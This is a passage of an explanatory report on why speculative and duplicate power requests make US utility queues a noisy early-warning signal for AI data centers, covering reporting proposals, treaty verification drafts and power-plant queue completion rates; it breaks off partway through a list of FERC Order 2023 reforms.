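# Speculative and duplicate power requests as noise in early warning of AI data centers

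## How data centers request power and why many requests are never built

A data center is a building or campus that houses computers, and those now planned for artificial intelligence can need as much electricity as a city. Engineers measure this demand in megawatts (MW, a million watts) and gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts). One gigawatt can supply about 750,000 homes, according to the trade site Techstrong.it, so a 100-megawatt data center uses about as much electricity as 75,000 homes.

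Before a site of that size can get power, its developer has to ask the local utility whether the grid can supply it. This application or inquiry is a power request. Utilities classify a single site that asks for a very large supply as a large load. The cut-off varies by place. *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection* (Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), a review for the US Department of Energy, lists cut-offs of 20 megawatts in an Oregon law and 75 megawatts in a Texas law. A utility's queue consists of the requests it has received but has neither served nor removed.

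Developers request power before they build, so a queue of these requests could give early notice of AI data centers, meaning a report of a planned AI data center before it operates. A false alarm is a notice about a data center that is never built at that site, while a missed project is a data center that is built without triggering a notice in time. American queues would currently produce many false alarms, mostly because a request commits the developer to very little.

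### From inquiry to energization

The American power industry has no single procedure for connecting large loads. Power plants that want to join the grid go through a standardized queue, whereas utilities have mostly handled large customers case by case, as Powell and colleagues note. A software supplier told the energy news outlet Latitude Media that many grid companies have tracked these customers in spreadsheets and project binders. The procedures still share the same elements, which *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (2026), by the grid engineers' association ESIG, lists as technical studies, legal agreements and procedural requirements. Most utilities go through them in roughly the following order.

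A developer begins by sending the utility an inquiry that states a location, a size in megawatts, a voltage and the date on which it wants service, according to RMI's *Understanding Large Load Interconnection*, a guide from an energy research nonprofit. At this point the utility knows only those facts and the name on the form. The developer also knows whether it has land, money and a signed tenant, and how many other utilities it has written to. The inquiry often costs little beyond staff time. CPS Energy, San Antonio's utility, charges its fees at the next step, the engineering analysis.

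That analysis is called the load study. In Texas, where ERCOT operates the main grid, engineers test each request of 75 megawatts or more against reliability standards and work out which new transmission facilities or operating limits the grid would need, according to ERCOT's *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025). The developer must provide technical details, such as how fast the computers ramp up and how much reliability they require. When El Paso Electric (2025) finishes its studies, it tells the applicant which facilities the connection requires, roughly what they will cost and how long they will take, which is probably what the developer most wanted to know. Powell and colleagues report a refundable study deposit of $14,000 at ERCOT and a 2025 Texas law that sets study fees of at least $100,000.

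The customer then signs a service agreement, the contract under which the utility supplies power and the customer commits to pay. Some utilities split this agreement into several documents. Dominion Energy, which serves the world's densest cluster of data centers in northern Virginia, uses three. The first is an engineering letter, under which Dominion starts design work. A customer can request it once it has an engineered site plan and site control (proof that it owns, leases or has an option on the land). The second is a construction letter, and the third is the electric service agreement itself.

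Developers face larger financial commitments at this stage. In 2025, Dominion proposed that data centers pay for at least 60 percent of their contracted demand, and Appalachian Power, another Virginia utility, proposed at least 80 percent, the trade publication Utility Dive reported. Minimum contract terms for large customers now average 10.8 years, up from 4.6 before 2024, according to filings cited in TechRadar's *How do you know what's real?*. Analysts at Enverus, an energy data company, told Utility Dive that terms like those of the utility AEP Ohio could add $10 million to the first-year costs of a 100-megawatt site. Utilities may also ask for financial security, meaning cash, a letter of credit or a guarantee that the developer can lose if it drops the project.

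A signed agreement does not always put much money at stake, though. *FERC rejects ComEd’s cancellation of PowerHouse Hillwood data center contract* (Howland, 2026) describes a planned 1.8-gigawatt, $20 billion data center in Joliet, Illinois. The developer had a transmission security agreement with the Chicago utility ComEd, backed by a letter of credit for one dollar. ComEd tried to cancel the agreement, but in September 2026 the federal energy regulator refused to let it.

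Powell and colleagues say that developers design and build a data center in six to twelve months, while the transmission lines to serve it typically take five to ten years. The first range looks short for the biggest campuses, since Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, which summarizes an International Energy Agency (IEA) outlook, puts some massive projects at one to five years. By either estimate, the grid takes longer. Nieboer's *Scarcity Distortions* draws on an Enverus study of 5,901 completed transmission upgrades, in which the slowest tenth took at least 54 to 62 months from authorization to service, depending on the market. The application and the load study come before authorization, so those months don't include them.

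The last step is energization, when the utility connects the site and allows it to draw power. The site may still take years to reach the amount in its contract. Sites increase their power use at different rates, which Wood Mackenzie, an energy consultancy, lists as one reason the totals are hard to interpret.

### A request as an option

A place in a power queue works much like a financial option, which is a right to buy something later at terms fixed now, with no duty to do so. The developer pays a small sum, waits to see which site gets power, permits and a tenant, and lets the other places lapse. Explaining the surplus of requests to Utility Dive, former Texas utility commissioner Karl Rábago said developers will "buy queue positions all day long" because a place costs less than their weighted chance of wanting to use it.

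Developers have a strong incentive to file requests even for sites they will probably never use. Suppose, hypothetically, that a place in the queue costs $100,000 and the developer sees a one-in-ten chance of wanting to build there. Filing pays if a usable connection would then be worth more than $1 million. That threshold is low compared with the investment involved. At the Joliet project's rate of about $11 million per megawatt, even a 50-megawatt site would represent about $550 million, and it would lose money every month it stood without power.

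A developer that plans to build only one data center can improve its odds of getting power on time by filing requests with several utilities. If each of five utilities has a 30 percent chance of delivering power by the date the developer needs, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one will deliver on time is 83 percent. Jason Carolan of Flexential, a data center developer, told Latitude Media that a couple of years earlier his company could get power almost anywhere in the country within a year. Now it sells facilities two or three years ahead, asks utilities for plans reaching five to seven years out, and often talks to several utilities at once to see which request will come through first.

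Developers also request power to learn how much spare capacity a utility has at a given location, since few utilities publish this and a load study can reveal it. Powell and colleagues describe many speculative requests as a search for information about cost and timing, and suggest that publishing some of it up front could reduce the number of filings.

Fees have to be large to deter speculative requests. ERCOT's $14,000 deposit is refundable, so a developer loses only the use of the money for a while. ComEd now charges $1 million to anyone who seeks 50 megawatts or more, according to POWER Magazine's *Phantom Data Centers Didn't Break the Power Grid*. That would deter a land broker with no backers. But at the Joliet rate, it is less than 0.2% of the cost of a 50-megawatt site, and a well-funded company could easily pay similar fees in several states.

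Longer waits lead careful developers to apply earlier and seek more places in the queue, and the added requests lengthen the wait for everyone. Utilities also spend time studying projects that are later withdrawn. When a project drops out after its study, engineers may have to redo the studies of other projects, because each result depends on assumptions about what else will connect.

### Five ways a queue misleads

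People in the industry use the term "phantom data centers" for several situations, which differ in who is at fault, if anyone, and in what would reveal them.

A speculative request comes from a party that lacks the land, the money, a customer or a firm intention to build. The POWER Magazine commentary, by Flexential's vice president of energy, lists private equity funds, land brokers and shell companies among those who secure a place in the queue and wait, betting that someone will buy land that comes with power. Flexential competes with these parties for grid capacity, so its account is not neutral. Latitude Media reports that industry insiders call the flimsiest applicants "two people and a dog in a pickup truck." Brian Fitzsimons, whose company GridUnity sells queue-management software to utilities, told the outlet that he would screen applicants by charging fees that are based on the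 project's size and come due as the request advances.

Serious developers also file the same project in several places. In August 2026, Severin Borenstein, an energy economist at the University of California, Berkeley, called the practice routine, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Economist Warns Data Center Interconnection Requests May Be Inflated* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Data Centers That Don’t Exist Yet Are Already Haunting the Grid* describes different utilities counting the needs of the same potential project two, three or four times. Astrid Atkinson, a former Google engineering director who now runs the grid-software company Camus Energy, told Utility Dive that Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google each propose several times more projects than they are likely to need, because they cannot be sure of power or permits at any one site.

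Duplicate requests can also arise when no developer files twice. Say a technology company wants 500 megawatts somewhere in a region. Four developers each find a parcel and file a request, because the company won't take a bid seriously without a credible date for power. The utilities now hold 2,000 megawatts of requests for 500 megawatts of need. All four developers are honest, and each would build if it won. POWER Magazine's commentary describes the underlying deadlock, in which utilities want signed contracts before they invest, while customers want to see infrastructure before they sign. Peter Freed, formerly Meta's director of energy strategy, has seen a related problem from the buyer's side, where the same project reaches a technology company through several bids and its staff need time to notice. Duplicates from competing developers are probably the hardest to catch. A rule requiring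 each developer to disclose its other requests would not reveal them, since none of the four has any. Somebody would have to ask who the end customer is, and there may not be one yet.

Speculative and duplicate requests hold a place without a settled plan to build at that site. An oversized request is for a real site but asks for too much power. Nieboer argues that developers ask for more than they will ultimately use because power is hard to get. The Hindustan Times reports that the average request at the Texas utility Oncor grew from under 100 megawatts to about 700. That growth alone does not prove padding, since AI campuses have become bigger, and a utility cannot easily tell whether a developer needs all the power it requested until the site has run for a few years. Oversized requests do limited harm to early warning because they still point to a real project, but a reader who used the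 megawatts to estimate computing power would overestimate it.

The last case is a real project that opens late. If a transformer is on back order or a new power line is three years late, a data center due in 2027 may not open until 2030. Anyone who checked in 2028 would have recorded a false alarm. Published figures often don't separate delayed projects from canceled ones. PJM's market monitor, which watches the largest US grid, recently gave one combined total for data center load that customers had canceled or delayed. Delays can also cause serious projects to fail. Powell and colleagues report that many projects in the western states failed because of long waits and poor communication from utilities. Others fail for local reasons. The developer Tract, for example, dropped a plan for 30 buildings near Phoenix after residents opposed it. An abandoned request is therefore weak evidence that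 the applicant was never serious.

All of these errors tend to make a queue overstate how much will be built. A queue can also miss projects, chiefly data centers that generate their own electricity. According to a lawsuit cited by Utility Dive, Elon Musk's AI company xAI ran 35 gas turbines at its site near Memphis, on its own side of the utility's meter. Powell and colleagues say that nearly all sites with their own generation still need a grid connection, so there is usually some request, but its size may be a poor guide to the size of the data center.

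### Why utilities cannot see the duplicates

Utilities have difficulty recognizing duplicate requests in their queues because developers and their agents buy land and file papers through limited liability companies with uninformative names. They also require the people they deal with to sign non-disclosure agreements. Utility Dive attributes this secrecy to fear of competitors and local opposition, both ordinary business motives.

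A developer can request power for the same project from three neighboring utilities under different company names, for different parcels and perhaps for slightly different sizes. A confidentiality agreement may stop each utility's staff from comparing requests with the others. Load requests carry no standard disclosure duty like the one for power plants, so there is no common list to search for matches. Even Texas, which has gone further than most states on disclosure, until recently let an applicant name only an affiliated company and not the ultimate owner, as Reuters reported in September 2026.

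Zachary Ruzycki, who plans resources for the Minnesota cooperative Great River Energy, told Utility Dive that some of the requests he sees could be duplicates and that he has no good way to tell which. He added that in a sense it makes no difference to him, because a utility has an obligation to serve, and if the applicant has the land and the ability to build, the cooperative must find the power. That duty partly explains why utilities tolerate doubtful requests. Wrongly turning away a real customer would be a failure to do their job, while keeping a request that never gets built mostly wastes engineering time, at least until the utility starts building for it.

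### The national totals

The largest published total is from Wood Mackenzie, which reported in August 2026 that developers had requested 1,066 gigawatts for US data centers, equal to about 83 percent of the country's utility-scale generating capacity at the end of 2025. It expects utilities to commit to serving about 28 percent of that. TechRadar breaks this share down into about 12 percent that already has firm commitments and another 17 percent that looks likely (the sum is 29, presumably because of rounding). Wood Mackenzie separately rates 23 percent of disclosed requests as "high confidence", but this is an assessment of requests on file and shouldn't be read as a revision of the 28 percent forecast.

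Neither figure is a forecast of how much data center capacity will be built. Twenty-eight percent of 1,066 gigawatts is close to 300 gigawatts. Tom's Hardware reports that the IEA counts about 120 gigawatts of data center capacity worldwide today and expects another 120 by the end of the decade. If the IEA and Wood Mackenzie are both roughly right, a large part of what American utilities commit to will either come after 2030 or never run at the contracted level. Wood Mackenzie says the high-confidence share has fallen over the last few quarters because new requests arrive faster than old ones advance or drop out.

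Reuters's own count, published on September 1, 2026, came to more than 700 gigawatts, over ten times industry estimates of what US data centers now use. Reuters added the Texas queue, about 474 gigawatts, to some 270 gigawatts that ten large utilities in the Midwest, the Mid-Atlantic and the South had mentioned in their latest earnings calls. The total covers only part of the country and includes some very large customers that aren't data centers, though most are. A developer that filed in both Texas and Ohio would appear twice.

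Both totals rest on numbers that utilities compile by different rules. Reuters found no set standard, with some utilities reporting only signed contracts and others reporting every inquiry. Dominion reported about 40 gigawatts of data center capacity under contract in December 2024, but this included projects with only an engineering letter, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Dominion Energy nearly doubles data center capacity under contract to 40GW*. Another utility might call those projects inquiries. Dominion's total had passed 53 gigawatts by the summer of 2026, based on figures in Oladimeji's *Dominion Energy Secures Over 5GW of New Contracted Data Center Capacity* (2026). Cleanview, a company that tracks data center projects, complains in *Which Utilities and Grids Are Seeing the Most Data Center Demand?* that utilities often do not break their pipelines down by stage. The totals also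 change when utilities change their rules. The utility group Exelon cut its count of high-probability load by about 40 percent after it began to demand stricter collateral.

Utilities disagree just as much about how to count the requests in their demand forecasts. The industry research body Electric Power Research Institute surveyed large utilities in September 2024. Of the 24 that said how they handle requests, 10 included the full requested capacity in their forecasts, 8 included a reduced amount and 6 left the requests out, according to Powell and colleagues. Utilities that reduce the amount look at signs of a project's maturity, such as land purchases, permits and signed agreements. Privately, the utilities seem to have been skeptical of the requests. Ten of those surveyed had data center requests equal to at least half of their current peak demand, but none expected data centers to exceed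 35 percent of peak within five years.

### The "five to ten times" estimate

Discussions of phantom data centers often cite a ratio that traces back to Atkinson, who told Utility Dive in 2025 that requests outnumber the data centers "actually being built" by five to ten times. She called the figure conservative but gave no data for it. She knows the field well, and her company sells software to utilities that have this problem. Later that year, Powell and colleagues wrote that some analysts put requests at as many as ten times the data centers that developers will ultimately build. They cited three publications, one of which, the Latitude Media article, contains no such ratio. The estimate is still an informed guess, although it is now presented as a finding in a government-sponsored report.

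Atkinson's comparison is also easy to misread, because it sets requests against data centers under construction at the same time. In a fast-growing queue, requests would far outnumber construction sites even if every applicant meant to build, because most of them would have filed recently. An early-notice scheme needs the completion rate, which is the share of requests, by number or by megawatts, that end in a built and energized site. Measuring it requires following a batch of requests for years, and the current requests are too recent for that.

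Other figures on how many requests fail vary widely. Fitzsimons told Latitude Media that one of the largest US utilities had seen customers cancel nearly 30 percent of the applications they submitted in 2024. He was speaking in early 2025, when more could still fail. A public database that Latitude Media consulted showed 162 withdrawals among 521 requests since 1996, but it covers few regions and no longer lists many withdrawn and finished projects. ITPro's *Energy providers are flying blind thanks to unpredictable AI data center demands* reports a survey by the consultancy Capgemini in which two-thirds of electricity executives spoke of phantom requests, "with 19% of these never materializing," but the wording doesn't make clear what the 19 percent is a share of. At the other extreme, Utility Dive counted at least 11 data center campuses proposed around Minneapolis and St. Paul since 2020,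 of which one, Meta's, had begun construction by early 2025.

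## Proposals for early notice of AI data centers

Utilities use their queues of power requests to plan the grid. A government may want early notice of AI data centers to learn what its own companies will soon be able to train, or to be assured that a rival is not breaking an international agreement. Notice before a site opens gives officials time to ask questions, arrange inspections and install monitoring equipment.

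Any scheme for early notice of AI data centers must define what counts as evidence of a plan. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed relying on companies' own statements of their plans. The most detailed draft treaty relies on shipments of AI chips. Neither starts from power requests, although developers usually file those years earlier.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence. It directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing the most powerful AI models, and from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster (a set of networked machines that can work on one job). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024. In September it proposed a rule in the Federal Register (2024) that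 would have made the reporting regular. BIS argued that, for national defense, the government needed to know how many US companies were developing such models, planned to, or had the hardware to do so.

The duty would have applied to US citizens, permanent residents and organizations, and to anyone located in the country, once they crossed either of two thresholds. The first was a training run of more than 10^26 operations, and the second was a cluster with networking faster than 300 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. An Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of that time, performs just under 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so a cluster would need about 100,000 of them to reach the threshold. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would draw about 70 megawatts, close to the 75 megawatts at which Texas law classifies a customer as a large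 load. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

Companies would have reported four times a year, and each notice would have covered plans for the next six months. A notice due on April 15, for example, would have had to list everything planned until October 15. The notice could have been a short email. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them.

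The proposal applied to anyone who "plans, within six months, to engage in" a listed activity, but it did not define "plan." The explanatory text also used the phrase "having the intent to develop," without defining "intent." BIS defined a dozen other terms, including "company" and "training run." It set no test for when a plan existed, such as a board decision, a land purchase, a chip order or a power contract. One company might have reported a cluster when its engineers first sketched it, and another only after paying for the chips.

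The start of the six months was also unclear, because the listed activity was "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" a cluster. If construction counted as developing, notice was due up to six months before work began. If a company instead used the delivery date of the machines, BIS might have heard about a site only when the building was nearly finished. Either way, the local utility would probably have known about the site well before BIS did, although it might not have known who would use it or for what.

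BIS gave little thought to plans that fall through. After a notice, a company with nothing further to report would have had to affirm "no applicable activities" in each of the next seven quarters, and a company that had dropped a planned cluster could have done the same. The explanatory text mentions reporting "changes" since the last report, which might include a cancellation, but the regulation itself had no step for withdrawing a plan. BIS would have had to ask whether a missing cluster had been canceled, was late, or was now under another company's name.

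### What commenters said about plans

Most of the argument over the rule was about how often companies should report. The comment from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, dealt most directly with changing plans. MIRI (2024) supported the six-month horizon but warned that AI developers have trouble knowing everything they will do in that time. It proposed that companies report departures from their stated plans promptly, for example within a week, and that BIS track how accurately AI companies predict their own next six months. Tracking this would have produced a record of how often companies carry out their stated plans, which no utility queue yet offers.

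MIRI also wanted BIS to ask about plans for new clusters, upgrades to power infrastructure and long-term agreements with electricity providers. A signed electricity agreement is usually better evidence than a power request, but BIS would still have relied on the company's account of its agreements rather than the utility's records.

Business groups wanted to report less often than quarterly. CCIA (2024), a trade association of computer and internet companies, asked for one or two reports a year and said quarterly notices would also burden BIS, whose staff would have to review large amounts of information quickly. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for annual reports. BIS had estimated that the work would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies, and both groups thought this was too low. Both also said it was unclear whether a company had to keep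 reporting a cluster it had already reported.

Annual reports would have left a gap, because neither group proposed looking more than six months ahead. If a company reported each January on its plans through July, a cluster it decided on in March and acquired in September would first appear in the following January's report, when the company already had it.

The Chamber's letter also suggests one reason plans change. It lists the business staff who forecast customers' computing needs among the teams that would have to contribute to a report. A cloud company's plans for a cluster therefore depend partly on expected sales, and a notice filed in good faith could turn out wrong because a customer went elsewhere.

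Two other nonprofits wanted BIS to get more information than the quarterly notices would provide. The Future of Life Institute called reports on current and planned activity a good first step and asked for more detail on safety practices and past activity. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* proposed a voluntary reporting channel for company staff and third parties. That channel would matter most where an owner did not disclose a site.

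The rule appears never to have taken effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in an online collection of AI policies, listed it as not finalized in November 2024. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which contained the instruction that BIS was carrying out. It is unclear whether the department formally withdrew the proposal. Either way, nobody has quarterly notices that would show how many planned clusters companies went on to build.

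### Draft rules for an international agreement

An agreement between rival states faces a harder problem, because a government might help its own companies hide a site. The most detailed example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary from MIRI's technical governance team. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations and monitors nearly all AI chips. Monitoring would apply to clusters larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent, which cost about $500,000 in 2025.

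Under this draft, each member state would have 120 days to give a new international body a register of every such cluster in its territory, listing the location and the type and number of chips. It would then update the register at least every 90 days. Owners would first have to report their clusters to their own government.

The article on locating chips requires 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, and the international body must approve the transfer. Monitors would also track new chips from the factory to their installation in a declared facility. The article does not require anyone to declare a building before chips go into it. Tying notice to chips avoids most of the noise in power queues. A land broker with an option on a field has no chips to move, so a speculative power request would never produce a notice. But the notice comes very late, when the building may have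 been under construction for years and inspectors have two weeks to prepare.

Scher and colleagues also sketch looser steps that could come before a full treaty. In one, the United States and China would exchange confidential annual statements on their most consequential AI systems, including data center locations and capacities, and notify each other before major training runs. Scher and colleagues do not specify whether the annual statements would include sites under construction.

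The draft uses electricity as a check on what states declare. A data center with hundreds of thousands of chips uses as much power as a small city, and the transmission lines to it are hard to hide. Inspectors could visit sites found to have unexplained high consumption. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might also visit every aluminum smelter to check that nobody has secretly converted one into a data center. These checks rely on current power use and existing transmission lines, not on applications for future supply.

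They add that states could share electricity data more easily than most intelligence because it is less sensitive. That seems plausible for meter readings, but less so for power requests, because developers already guard those with non-disclosure agreements.

Power records would also miss most of the clusters this draft covers. The chips at a site with 10,000 H100s need about 7 megawatts. Even with cooling and other equipment, the site would probably fall below the 20-megawatt cut-off in Oregon's law. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites of that size by other means. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

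*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organization RAND, starts from computing that already exists. It considers uses of thousands of AI chips over several months and divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that the uses an operator declares are within the rules and that no undeclared uses exist, which includes checking for hidden data centers.

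The paper proposes six largely independent layers of evidence for these tasks: security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, physical sensors, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The sensors include power meters inside known data centers, which would let inspectors compare the measured electricity with the computing that the operator reported. An operator that secretly ran an extra training job would have consumption it couldn't account for. None of the layers requires anyone to declare planned sites or is built on utility records, though an intelligence agency could try to obtain those records. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as supplements.

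More recent proposals link AI policy more closely to the grid. ARI's *Information is Power* (2026) argues for data center transparency on energy grounds. It cites a highest-level alert from May 2026 in which NERC, the North American grid's reliability watchdog, warned about the type and amount of demand from data centers. IFP, a Washington think tank, wants the federal energy regulator, FERC, to offer AI data centers a "speed-for-security bargain" as part of its rules for connecting large loads. A public authority would then treat a site specifically as an AI data center when its developer requests power. However, IFP aims to make the sites more secure, not to warn an inspectorate about them. No published proposal seems to use the power request itself to trigger AI oversight yet, although one could easily have escaped notice in such a young field.

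None of the provisions described here covers placeholders or what happens when a declared plan lapses. This is understandable in the treaty draft, since chips already in transit are seldom for speculative projects. Any proposal for notice before chips are shipped will have to cover both.

### Notice from owners and notice from utilities

In the previous section's example, four developers each file a power request in the hope of supplying the same technology company. Utility records would produce four notices, perhaps four years before the site opens, and three would be false alarms. Under a rule like the Commerce proposal, the developers would probably report nothing, because none of them plans to own a cluster. The technology company would send one accurate notice, perhaps six months before it takes possession of the machines.

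Data center owners know which of their power requests they mean to use, so a company that has filed for the same project with five utilities can report it as one project. Owners also know whether a building will hold AI chips or ordinary servers, while a utility knows how many megawatts were requested and has no need to know what the computers are for. Owners can also explain a delay or cancellation if a reporting rule requires it.

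But an owner also decides when a vague intention has become a plan, and it may have reasons to decide late. A company that fears competitors or local opposition would rather not put a site on a government list, and one that intends to break the rules won't report at all. A utility usually has no reason to hide what its customers compute, and it cannot serve a large site without hearing about it first. The Belfer Center, at Harvard, notes that utilities historically handled power requests first come, first served, which rewards developers for filing early. Early filing gives anyone reading the queue more warning, though it also fills the queue with projects that won't be built.

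An inspectorate that held both power requests and owners' notices could check them against each other. It could look for large requests with no matching notice and ask who the end customer is. A notice could also show that several requests are for one project. The inspectorate would need legal authority to obtain information covered by the non-disclosure agreements, and strong enough confidentiality promises that companies would report truthfully. The Commerce proposal addressed part of this, because the Defense Production Act, its legal basis, restricts the release of what companies report.

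The independence of utility records also depends on the country. American utilities are mostly private companies or local bodies, and the federal government would find it hard to make all of them falsify their queues of power requests. China's grid companies belong to the state, so if the Chinese government wanted to hide a site, its rivals could put little trust in those companies' queues and would rely instead on evidence they could collect themselves.

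### What each kind of error costs

The burden of a false alarm depends mainly on how officials respond. Wood Mackenzie's count totals 1,066 gigawatts. If the average request were about 700 megawatts, as it is at the Texas utility Oncor, that would be about 1,500 requests. The actual number is probably higher, since few utilities see requests that large. If an official needed 40 hours per request to look up the land records, call the developer and search for duplicates, checking 1,500 requests once would take 60,000 hours, or roughly 35 people working for a year, which a national agency could afford.

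Visiting every proposed site would be difficult. Scher and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities worldwide, and the American queue alone could contain twice as many entries. Their draft forbids states to spread AI chips over more places than inspectors can monitor, which suggests that they expect inspectors to be scarce. Inspectors who find several empty fields may also start to assume that the next notice is a false alarm, and could then miss a real project.

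A rival government could make more serious mistakes. If it assumed that every request in the American queue would be built, it would expect the United States to add several times more computing capacity than is likely, and it might speed up its own program in response. Under the draft treaty, a false alarm could lead to a demand for a challenge inspection, which needs the approval of a council whose first members are the United States and China. The draft also allows members to take protective action against a violator, up to disabling its chips, and includes a dispute settlement process intended to limit such action to cases where it is necessary.

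Lapsed plans are a particular problem between rival countries. Suppose the United States declares a planned 500-megawatt site and the developer then abandons it. Satellite images show an empty field, but China cannot easily tell whether the developer canceled the project or moved it somewhere undeclared. Scher and colleagues warn that suspicion of covert development could cause the whole arrangement to collapse. Unlike a domestic agency, which can ask the developer, a foreign government needs evidence it can verify, such as proof that the utility has released the reserved power and that nobody else holds the chips.

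How much a missed project matters depends on what the notice is for. If the Commerce Department had missed a cluster for one quarter, its information about the industry would have been out of date for three months. That might still have mattered, because a cluster at the reporting threshold could complete a 10^26-operation training run in about twelve days, much less than the time between two reports.

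The treaty draft leaves a far smaller margin. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach the banned 10^24 operations. At the same efficiency, an undeclared site with 100,000 H100s would reach that total in less than three hours, so a notice that arrives after the site opens is too late to prevent a violation. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligent AI could kill everyone and that nobody can be allowed to build it even once, so they would accept a great many false alarms to avoid missing one project. Someone who thinks that danger is remote would give more weight to the burden on companies, as the business groups did in 2024.

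As a rule of thumb, a notice is worth checking when the chance that it is real, multiplied by the harm of missing a real site, outweighs the effort of the check. If missing a site is as bad as wasting 1,000 desk checks, officials should look into any notice with better than a one-in-1,000 chance of being real, and requests in even the worst American queue are well above that threshold. If each check means an international inspection and missing a site is only five times as bad as a wasted trip, the chance has to exceed one in five, and many speculative requests would fall short. Missing a notice also does less harm than missing a site altogether, because inspectors may still find the site through chip sales records, whistleblowers or its power use once it is running.

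## Completion rates in the power-plant connection queue

Officials need a completion rate to decide whether a notice is worth checking, but data center requests are still too recent to provide one. The closest substitute is the record for power plants. Power plant developers also need permission to connect to the grid and request it for far more projects than they build, but they have done so long enough that most of the older requests have a known outcome.

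Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government-funded research center, compiles these requests every year. *Queued Up* (Rand, Manderlink and colleagues, 2025) covers the period to the end of 2024. The lab published newer figures in July 2026, but they change the overall picture little.

### How the older requests turned out

Rand and colleagues gathered more than 80 lists of connection requests from 56 grid operators and utilities, which together cover about 97 percent of US generating capacity. They sorted the requests by whether the plant was operating, the developer had withdrawn, or the request was still pending. They calculated completion rates using only requests filed from 2000 to 2019 in areas with comprehensive records, which left 19,510 requests with a combined capacity of 3,144 gigawatts. They also followed a smaller set of projects whose developers had signed a connection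 agreement.

| Status at the end of 2024 | Requests filed 2000–2019, by number | By capacity | Agreements signed 2000–2021, by number | By capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating | 19% | 13% | 49% | 42% |
| Withdrawn | 72% | 77% | 36% | 43% |
| Still pending | 9% | 10% | 14% | 15% |

Fewer than one request in five became a working plant. The share is lower by capacity because big projects failed more often than small ones. This suggests that the largest data center requests may not be the most reliable. Developers completed 30 percent of gas plant requests but only 13 percent of solar requests and 8 percent of battery requests. By capacity, they completed 22 percent in Texas and 8 percent in New York.

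In the July 2026 edition, 13 percent of the capacity requested from 2000 to 2020 was online by the end of 2025, and developers had withdrawn 75 percent, according to the American Public Power Association, a trade group for publicly owned utilities.

As with data centers, a withdrawal does not prove that the applicant was never serious, because a serious applicant may fail to get land, permits, a power buyer or financing.

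### Why recent requests cannot be scored

The median plant completed in 2024 took 55 months to go from request to operation, up from 36 months for plants completed in 2015. A plant requested in 2023 had almost no chance of running by the end of 2024, however good the project. Including such requests would have lowered the completion rate only because they were too recent.

Leaving out the pending requests doesn't solve this, because withdrawals usually happen sooner than completions. In a hypothetical batch of 100 requests, developers withdraw 20 in each of the first four years and complete the other 20 in the fifth. After two years, 40 requests have been settled, all by withdrawal, so the completion rate among settled requests is zero, although the true rate is 20 percent.

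Rand and colleagues avoid most of this problem by counting only requests that had at least five years to reach completion. About 10 percent of the capacity was still pending, so the final completion rate for requests from 2000–2019 could be anywhere between 13 and 23 percent. Data center requests filed in 2025 would reach the same minimum age in 2030.

Comparing completions and withdrawals in a single year is also misleading. In *733 GW Withdrew from U.S. Interconnection Queues in 2025*, Zhang and Talley (2026) count 50 gigawatts of plants that began operating that year. That is about 6 percent of the capacity completed or withdrawn in 2025. But most of the new plants had joined the queue around 2019 or 2020, before it peaked, while many of the withdrawals came from later, larger batches. Zhang and Talley work for Interconnection.fyi, which supplies Berkeley Lab's data and sells it commercially.

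### What a signed agreement adds

A new power plant cannot connect to the grid without a connection agreement, which sets the terms of operation and the developer's share of grid upgrade costs. This agreement is the counterpart of a data center's service agreement.

The completion rate was 49 percent by number for projects with a signed connection agreement, up from 19 percent, and roughly tripled by capacity. The comparison is approximate because only 12 grid operators and utilities supply signing dates, and more than half of the sample comes from Texas and from MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest. Developers still abandoned about half of the capacity among signed projects that have reached an outcome, so a signature is limited evidence that a project will be built.

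Waiting for a signed agreement also shortens the warning. For plants completed in 2024, the median time to completion was 55 months from the request and 35 months from the agreement. A notice at signing would therefore have come roughly 20 months later than one at the request, but still almost three years before the plant opened. The two medians come from different samples, so the 20-month gap is only a rough guide. Waiting for the agreement would not have missed any of these plants, because each one needed a signed agreement.

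That would be a good trade for some uses. In the earlier example of an international inspection, a visit was worthwhile if the site had more than a one-in-five chance of being real. A power-plant request, at 19 percent, is just below that threshold, while a signed agreement is well above it.

### How Order 2023 was meant to deter speculation

Holding a place in the power-plant queue cost little for two decades. Under FERC's 2003 rules, grid operators studied requests one at a time, in order of arrival, for a modest refundable deposit. Mondaq's *FERC Upholds Reforms to Interconnection Process* describes how developers often filed several requests for one project to find the most efficient connection point. A late withdrawal could force new studies, as it can for data centers, and shift the cost of grid upgrades to the developers who stayed. In one example from FERC, a late withdrawal shifted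 $9 million of costs to others, even after they had received a share of the penalty.

FERC's answer was Order 2023, which it issued in July 2023. The order told the grid operators and utilities under its authority to make four main changes:

- They study requests in groups instead of one by one, which removes much of the reward for filing first.
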